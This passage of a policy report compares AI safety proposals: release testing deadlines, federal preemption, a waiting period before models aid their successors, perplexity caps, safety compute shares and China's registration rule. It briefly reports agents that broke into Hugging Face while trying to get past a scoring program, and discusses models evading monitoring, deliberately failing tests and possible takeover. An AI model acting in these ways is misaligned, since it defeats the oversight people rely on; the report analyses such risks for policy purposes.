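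| Proposal | Who is covered | What the testers examine | Who tests | Time allowed | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; only the largest need a verifier | Whether safeguards against catastrophe are adequate | The company, then a licensed private verifier | A report at least every six months; release doesn't wait | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |
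| Warner's earlier bill | Developers of models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks | The model itself, including its weights | The NSA | At least 21 days before release | Nobody, in PolicyRisk's summary |
| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10²⁵ operations, with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | The company, then an independent evaluator | No fixed limit; too little time is a violation | An agency, perhaps only through a court |
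| OpenAI's blueprint | Developers of "the most capable" models, with no threshold given | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | CAISI | A legal deadline; release may go ahead if CAISI is late | Nobody |

### Three models and one team of testers

Suppose three companies submit models on the same day to an agency with one team, which can test only one model at a time. Each company must wait for its result unless a 45-day deadline passes first. The agency starts with model A, which needs 20 days of testing, and then tests model B, which needs 30. It tests model C last. Model C is a highly capable agent, and finding out whether it would accept correction takes 90 days.

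| Model | Testing needed | Release without a deadline | Release with a 45-day deadline | Testing done under the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 days | Day 20 | Day 20 | All of it |
| B | 30 days | Day 50 | Day 45 | 25 days |
| C | 90 days | Day 140 | Day 45 | None |

The deadline hardly affects A and B, but it cuts the wait for C by 95 days and puts C on the market untested. The selectivity premise requires the opposite. Models that are hard to assess benefit most from the deadline because they would otherwise wait longest.

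If the agency tested C first, under the deadline C would get half the testing it needs and A and B would get none. Without the deadline, A would wait 110 days and B 140, although each needs at most a month of testing. Companies with fairly safe models have good reason to want a limit on how long a busy agency can delay them.

More staff would solve part of this. With three teams instead of one, A and B would finish on days 20 and 30, but C would still be released on day 45 with half its tests undone. Khan suggests replacing automatic release with a limited extension. Another 45 days would let a single team finish B on day 50 and test C for 40 days. A better rule might give longer extensions to models whose results were still unclear, since a uniform extension doesn't distinguish a model delayed by a backlog from a worrying one.

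So far the example assumes that nobody can block a release. If C fails its test on day 140, its developer can publish the result and start selling the model the next day. A power to block would keep C off the market until somebody fixed it. If the repairs took 180 days and the agency needed another 90 to repeat its tests, C would come out on day 410. The power to block accounts for more of that delay than the test does, and it also gives the developer a reason to spend the time making C controllable.

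Even then, the rule delays only C's release, and in the meantime the developer's researchers could use C for more than a year to help develop the next model.

### Can CAISI do the work?

How often a deadline like this mattered would depend on CAISI's budget. According to Khan, the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act implied about $100 million a year. If each specialist cost $500,000 a year, including equipment and secure offices (a figure invented for illustration), that would pay for 200 people, about five times the safety staff of the European Union's AI Office.

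Khan thinks the money would run short mainly on salaries, because CAISI would be competing with the companies for the same few experts. Running the tests takes much less computing power than training a model. CAISI would also need classified computers and staff with security clearances. OpenAI's plan would give it several other jobs, including setting standards, certifying private assessors and working out how to measure recursive self-improvement. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so extra staff might still not know what test to run.

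The House sponsors' June draft had CAISI license the private verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Their July bill gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. In both versions, private organizations do most of the examining.

Supporters of private verifiers say that verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a fixed rule can. King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wants verifiers to compete and improve their methods. Khan replies that governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testers might be faster to set up and more independent.

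Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, since each company picks its own. The FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's license if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. A verifier that had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix could keep its license. Anthropic suggests that the government might rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Either measure would help, but revoking a license after a catastrophe would be too late to protect the people it harmed.

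### Do the rules protect large companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that would also bind their competitors, so critics suspect them of trying to keep those competitors out. The critics worry that the rules would cost newcomers too much and that the big companies would end up writing the tests. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry.

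Khan compares the cost of the audits and evaluations OpenAI proposes to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. The burden on start-ups depends on the threshold at which the requirements apply, which OpenAI doesn't give. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the House bill, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spares start-ups.

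A hypothetical start-up shows how much the thresholds differ. It has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and earns $15 million a year. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would only have to publish release reports and report incidents, because its three-year revenue of $45 million is too low to trigger further duties. Under Anthropic's framework, its research spending alone would make it subject to the full set of duties.

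Even so, the fees would do little to stop such a company. A fairly thorough audit might cost $1 million or a little more, about a thousandth of what the start-up spends on research. Waiting could hurt it much more, because a start-up with nothing else to sell earns nothing during the 45 days it waits for permission to release a model, while an established company can keep selling its old one. This objection is therefore stronger if the agency can block releases or works slowly.

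Exempting small companies could also leave some dangerous models unregulated. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would not be covered until Congress amended the law.

The second part of the charge is harder to answer. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. Some of this is unavoidable because most people who know how to test frontier models work for those companies or used to. Khan worries that a test written largely by industry would carry the government's authority, so a company could pass an easy test and advertise the result. Khan would let industry contribute but have CAISI publish its methods, get outsiders to check them and keep the final decision. The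 blueprint also says little about limits on staff moving between CAISI and the companies.

None of this shows that the companies are insincere. Anthropic asked for a power that the government could use against Anthropic, which suggests that it wasn't just seeking an advantage. But a company can believe in a rule and still benefit from it, so who writes the tests deserves more attention than anyone's motives.

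### Should federal law override state law?

Companies would rather follow one law than several. In its statement, Obernolte's office promises "a single, clear national standard". OpenAI wants Congress to adopt nationally the basic rules that California, New York and Illinois worked out, and to stop states from regulating the same risks. It calls this "reverse federalism". The three states' laws are already similar, so a national version would change little for the companies at first. It would mainly protect them from stricter state laws later.

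Opponents fear Congress would replace working laws with weaker ones. In September, ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which groups including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked for government-set safety standards and independent evaluations, with states remaining free to add their own requirements. Anthropic takes a position in between. It would let Congress override state law only after Congress passes rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only on the subjects those rules cover.

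The FRONTIER Act would restrict state AI laws indefinitely, which goes further than its House sponsors first proposed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft that would have overridden state law for three years, and reports that a safety group already thought that draft did too little. The Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover laws already in force, since Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says it is aimed at laws such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

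Khan warns that overriding state law is quick, but building the federal system that replaces it takes years. The FRONTIER Act would create such a gap. It sets no later date for the override, so that part would presumably take effect as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. California might therefore lose the power to enforce companies' frameworks a year before the federal duty began. Congress could fix this by adding a sentence that keeps each state law in force until its federal replacement is working.

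Under the bill, states could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers. These should include the unfair competition and public nuisance laws that California is using to sue OpenAI.

The bill would also require everyone in the federal government, including the president, to follow the emergency procedure before limiting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Companies might welcome that requirement after the summer of 2026. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Mark Warner, describes five Democratic senators' complaints about the administration's "haphazard responses" to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A written procedure with a hearing and a court would be more predictable, though it could slow officials down in an emergency.

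For someone who wants to delay uncontrollable systems, the FRONTIER Act is better than it first looks. The three state laws contain no power to stop a model, so states would give up only disclosure and audit rules, most of which the bill copies, in return for a federal power over training and internal use. But that power is useful only if the Secretary of Commerce is willing to use it. Even if the Secretary never issued an order, the bill would probably prevent states from requiring an outside safety assessment before a company trained or released a model.

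## A compulsory wait before a new model helps build the next

Most of the federal proposals would delay a model's release but let its developer keep using it to build the next one. In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Because the wait has a fixed length, forecasters can estimate how long it would delay superintelligence, which is much harder to do for a disclosure law.

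### How far AI has begun to build AI

Recursive self-improvement comes in degrees. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's own work changed. Until 2023 its staff wrote code and documents much as people at other technology companies did. For the next two years they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write and edit entire files. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor, and the successor would build another, without anybody taking part or understanding the work. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

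METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has measured how much AI already speeds up this work in more detail than any other outside group. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As in its OpenAI investigation, METR took no payment beyond free use of the company's models.

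METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

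A company can speed up for reasons other than AI doing the research. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training compute. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

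Outsiders can't check that last finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

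The assessment also exposed a weakness in safety frameworks that companies write and apply themselves. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though by less than a factor of 2. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version called a factor of 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of research. If extra precautions depend on whether a speed-up is 1.97 or 2, and the best outside estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, the company can honestly place itself on whichever side of the threshold it prefers.

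### What Amodei proposed

Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable and just as badly behaved. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

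The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned this into an outline for a law with five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A company would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would also test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as release. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes the main passages in a detailed reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026).

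The speed limit is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

This rule satisfies the timing premise better than anything now in force, since it applies when a new model would start to speed up research. It does less well on selectivity because, like a required certificate of control, it would sort models more by capability than by whether they accept correction. The wait would also end on schedule even if the tests were unfinished, like the 45-day deadline in the earlier example, unless the government used its power to block.

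The rule also has to define when the wait begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) considers a stricter version, in which the company may use a new model only for safety testing until the wait ends. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Before using a checkpoint, the company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of that exact version, and then wait a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. The auditor could later use the hash to confirm that the company was using the same version. The rule would cover any model substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. If each model were instead compared with the one just before it, a company could avoid the wait by making twenty small improvements in a row, none of them significant alone.

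The company could keep training the model while it waited. annawang considered forbidding that too, but thought it would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during a halt, so progress would jump when training resumed.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a small part of the plan. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. It is also delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news, so investors apparently didn't expect either step to cost the company much.

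### How long the wait would delay superintelligence

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delayed it by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the company has to wait again after each new AI model. It is still short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

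The forecasting model simulates a loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. According to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which adapts the model, it assumes that computing power grows by about 180 percent a year regardless of research progress. It also assumes that AI systems get steadily better at "research taste", the judgment of which experiments are worth running. The median forecast is that AI will outperform top experts at nearly all white-collar work by July 2027.

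A simpler calculation shows why the delay comes out so short. Let w be the length of the wait, and let r be how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. In w days, researchers using the old model do as much as they could have done in w/r days with the new one. Each wait therefore costs them

w × (1 − 1/r) days

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the old model does what the new one would have done in 40 days, so the company loses 20 days. If it takes six more generations of models to reach superintelligence, the total loss is 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the company loses just under 5 days each time and 28 days in all. These totals are close to Gould and Bostock's results, although 1.5 and six are invented numbers. Six such steps make research about 11 times as fast, which is at least in line with the tenfold speedup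 in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's work.

The following table changes one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Delay from each wait | Delay after six models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 days | 120 days |
| All research stops during the wait | 60 days | 360 days |
| The wait is 90 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| Each new model makes research only 1.2 times as fast | 10 days | 60 days |
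| Each new model makes research three times as fast | 40 days | 240 days |
| Three of the six models escape the rule | 20 days for the other three | 60 days |

The second row gives the estimate most people would make first, the wait multiplied by the number of models. Olle Häggström, a critic of Amodei's plan, calculates this for the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Six generations at 14 days each give 84 days, more than twice what Gould and Bostock found. Häggström says this assumes no progress during the waits, and calls it optimistic.

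The formula works only while each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If new models came out every 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep the latest two out of research at the same time, and research would at first run at less than half speed (1/1.5², or 0.44). The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest. This may explain why Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which comes later, by three and a half to five months. For the 14-day wait, the expected delays are about two weeks and four weeks.

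Lifland's figures support Gould and Bostock's less than they seem to, because both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modeling. Both sets also depend on companies obeying the rule. Lifland generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. A company could recover some of the lost time by preparing experiments to run on the day a wait ended. It might also have trouble telling which work counts as capability research. For example, an engineer who uses the new model to repair a tool that every team shares has helped capability research, even if nobody intended it.

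The uncertainty in the forecasts is far larger than the delay the wait would cause. ronbodkin splits research taste into two parts and assumes that one part, judging whether a measured gain is worth anything in real use, improves more slowly because success there is hard to measure. That change alone moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, or about five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

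Anthropic's later start to its next training run has even less effect. In Lifland's model, starting six weeks later causes a delay of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later run benefits from those improvements and nearly catches up.

### Too little, or the most that is feasible

Amodei wrote in his September essay that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting period would not gain that much time. They find that a 60-day wait gains about 2.1 days for each day of waiting. At that rate, gaining a full year would take a wait of about 175 days for each model. It would probably take more, because the gain per day falls as the wait gets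 longer (it is 2.6 days for a 14-day wait).

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require a deal with China because the American lead is much shorter than that. The AI Futures Project would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate. It also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and has suggested that only AI systems at least nine months old should assist with that research.

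Häggström rejects the whole approach, comparing Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do, and objects that Anthropic won't adopt even the 60-day wait unless its competitors have to do the same.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Amodei also thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models were too weak to deceive anybody or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models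 are much better subjects, so a year of studying them would be more useful now than in 2023.

That last argument is good, but it supports a long delay at least as well as a short one. If current models are so instructive, a company could learn a lot by studying them for two years before building stronger ones. The disagreement is mostly about whether the problem is nearly solved. Amodei thinks careful work over a year or two could make the risk very small. Lifland doubts that anyone is that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence, even with AI helping with the research. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, is closer to Lifland's view. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

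If Christiano is right about the date, a four-month delay would be large relative to the time left before superintelligence, but might well be too short to solve anything. If superintelligence is ten years away, four months would hardly matter, though a company would have far more time to prepare even without the delay.

### OpenAI's alternative: a limit on capability

OpenAI has proposed limits on how capable models may become, instead of a wait of a fixed number of days. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which companies would adopt common limits based partly on this measure and promise not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

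In principle this meets the selectivity premise much better than a waiting period does. A wait ends after 60 days even if nobody has learned anything, whereas a limit stays in place until people can control the systems they already have. But someone must be able to tell when the milestone is met, and researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a very capable system would accept correction.

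The proposed measure is perplexity, which comes from a model's pretraining loss. To calculate the loss, the company shows the model text it has not seen and records what probability it gave to each word that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is that probability. If a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2, or about 1.39. Perplexity is e raised to that power, here 4, so the model was about as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower loss. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the calculation is the same.)

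A limit on loss would have one clear advantage over the compute thresholds in today's laws, because it would account for more efficient training methods. Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation, so a limit on computation allows more capable models every year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure.

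Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own figures and three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes. First, the loss ignores whatever a model gains later from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's examples come partly from OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
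|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 is much more capable. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the strongest model in the table.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could shift its measured loss by changing the makeup of the training or the format of the test. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so only the trends are comparable, and a common limit would require companies to test on the same text. Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get past a scoring program, and rewarding models for finished tasks could encourage that kind of behavior.

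Vladimir Ivanov tested how much progress such a limit would leave. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares models that anyone can download. Among those with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable models (95 percent interval, 35 to 75 percent). If that holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

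Progress that would normally take 12 months would then take about 23, a delay of 11 months. The ends of Ivanov's interval give delays of 4 and 22 months. Even the shorter delay matches the one from a 60-day wait. However, the comparison favors the limit because it assumes that the limit stays fixed for the whole period and that companies don't move their effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to make that move.

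Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest of these to what makes a system uncontrollable, but a deceptive model would also have the most reason to fail that test on purpose.

### Would developers spend the time on safety?

Extra time helps only if it is long enough, which even supporters of the waiting period doubt, and if people spend it on making systems controllable. The waiting period helps a little with the second condition. Anthropic's version forbids only capabilities research with the new model, so its safety researchers can use the model two weeks before their colleagues can. But it doesn't require the company to assign more people or chips to safety. The capabilities researchers carry on with the old model, and by default the company divides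 the extra months between safety and capabilities as it would any others.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models that division in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Gan imagines a laboratory that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts. Gan bases the scenario on the AI Futures Project's worked example and assumes a 75 percent chance that people lose control along the way. That figure is a judgment, and Gan does not present it as an estimate.

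The laboratory can take extra computing power for safety from its customers, which leaves every new capability on schedule, or from capability research, which slows progress. The slowdown is less than proportional, because halving the research share cuts the pace to about 71 percent (1/√2) of its previous rate.

In this model, slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives. But the company also spends longer using AI systems that are already dangerous, and each month brings more chances for something to go wrong. A delay therefore reduces risk only if safety research makes enough progress to outweigh the extra exposure.

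Gan then limits customers' loss of service to the equivalent of about two months' worth. Within that limit, taking computing power from customers and spending it on safety early reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, it falls to 14 percent. Neither reduction delays any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

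In Gan's main scenario, nearly all of the gain comes from how the company divides its chips, which is a problem for the argument that rules should aim for delay. Rough arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If safety work gets 5 percent of the company's computing power, 126 extra days give it as much as about 6 days of the company's entire supply. Doubling the share to 10 percent over the 18 months would add about 27 days' worth, even ignoring the growth in chips. The arithmetic leaves out the thinking that safety researchers do in those 126 days without many chips, which may matter more.

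The result also depends on how real companies use their chips. Customers lose a lot from a delay if they could use all the computing power that research will free up when the race to superintelligence ends. But Gan cites one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of computing costs went to something other than serving paying customers. With a research share that large, slowing capability research becomes the smaller sacrifice to make for safety, so the case for delay is stronger for that company than for the hypothetical one.

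There is little evidence that developers would make either choice without a rule. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did spend its pause on security and alignment, but it had just lost control of its own research computers. In 2023 it pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Its supply has grown since, so the same chips are a smaller share of the total each year. Some researchers have asked for much more. Gan cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and others called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

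The AI Futures Project proposes legal minimums for the share of computing power that goes to safety research and to customers. An inspector could enforce part of this, since cloud companies can already tell whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder. A project that teaches an agent to follow complicated instructions more reliably might count as either, and it would make the agent better at building its successor.

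## China's registration rule and the race between countries

Rules in America and Europe achieve less if developers elsewhere build the same systems. China is the most important case because its best models are only a few months behind the American ones. China also regulates AI itself. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the government before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public.

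### How registration works

The rule comes from the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. It covers services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, including nearly any chatbot open to the public. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. Registration takes a company roughly four steps.

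1. It tests its service against a national standard and gathers records on its training data.
2. It makes two filings, one for the algorithm with the central CAC and one for the generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing".
3. Officials review the material, and the CAC adds the service to a public list.
4. The company displays the model's name and filing number on the product.

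An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed needs just a local registration. The process is officially a filing, not a license, but a company must complete it before it can lawfully open its service to the Chinese public. In practice, this lets the CAC block a release, which no official in California or Illinois can do.

Registration typically takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. Beijing's officials say they have cut the city's average to two months by guiding companies individually, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Cui (2025) gives the total as 64 registered services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), so the CAC approved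 more than one service a day that year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* puts the total at 796 by the end of February 2026, plus 481 apps with local registrations.

### What the test measures

The current standard took effect in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, nearly all of them kinds of content a model might generate.

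| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discriminating against people from a particular region |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Disclosing another company's trade secrets |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | Defaming somebody |
| Failures in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | Making gross scientific errors |

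The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and updates them every month. At least 90 percent of the model's sampled answers must contain none of the risks. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Some of the questions it should answer are about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids every sensitive subject would do badly.

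Part of the standard applies before training. If more than 5 percent of a data source is illegal or "unhealthy" material, the company may not train on that source. Companies must also check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behavior.

None of the 31 risks describes a model that copies itself, breaks into other computers or resists being switched off. A pass mark of 90 percent also makes sense only in tests for bad answers, because nobody would call a model controllable if it disabled its monitoring in one trial out of ten.

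The rule therefore puts a heavier burden on a harmless chatbot that readily discusses politics than on a dangerous agent that writes code. Such a test can miss dangerous abilities like those of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The research group Epoch AI found that the model could build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

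The rule also doesn't apply to a company that develops a model, or uses one internally, without offering it to the public in mainland China. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't cover military research or overseas operations either, and that the register generally doesn't show new versions of a model. A Chinese developer could therefore spend a year using an unregistered agent to build the agent's successor, and then register only the chatbot it sells.

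### What has changed since 2025

China has been adding rules on other risks, though mostly outside registration. In April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued measures on AI services that imitate human companions. According to gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), the measures require security management from deployment through upgrades to shutdown, and they took effect in July. That month the industry ministry was working on a safety benchmark for large models, which covers data leaks and false answers, among other subjects (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026).

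Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September, extending it to AI agents and open-source models. China's Supreme People's Court requires victims of generative AI software to show that the provider was at fault, but Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, notes that official commentary expects more care from developers as their systems become more autonomous. These changes come closer to addressing the problem of control, but none clearly requires a company to prove, before using a model, that it can stop that model.

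Officials do enforce the content rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin on AI law from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of one CAC campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. China thus does well on the compliance premise, because its government can make companies obey, but badly on selectivity, because it has mostly used that power to control what chatbots say.

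### Has registration slowed Chinese developers?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days each leading open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had matched that score 93 days earlier. Most of China's leading developers publish their models' parameters, so this lag is a fair guide to the gap between the countries, but American laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

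Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated in October that the gap in hacking was six to seven months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

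Moonshot probably didn't hold a finished Kimi K3.1 Pro for two months while it waited for officials. It already had a registered service, and it released this version only three months after Kimi K3. A wait that long would account for much of the gap, because it would mean Moonshot's engineers were only about a month behind. The gap has also shrunk, which doesn't suggest that registration is a growing burden. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its parameters came out in early 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro was 64.

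American limits on advanced chip exports are a more likely cause of the gap. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. A developer with a seventh of its rival's chips would need 140 days for a training run that took the rival 20. The 120-day delay is twice Beijing's average filing time, and it comes during training, where registration hardly applies.

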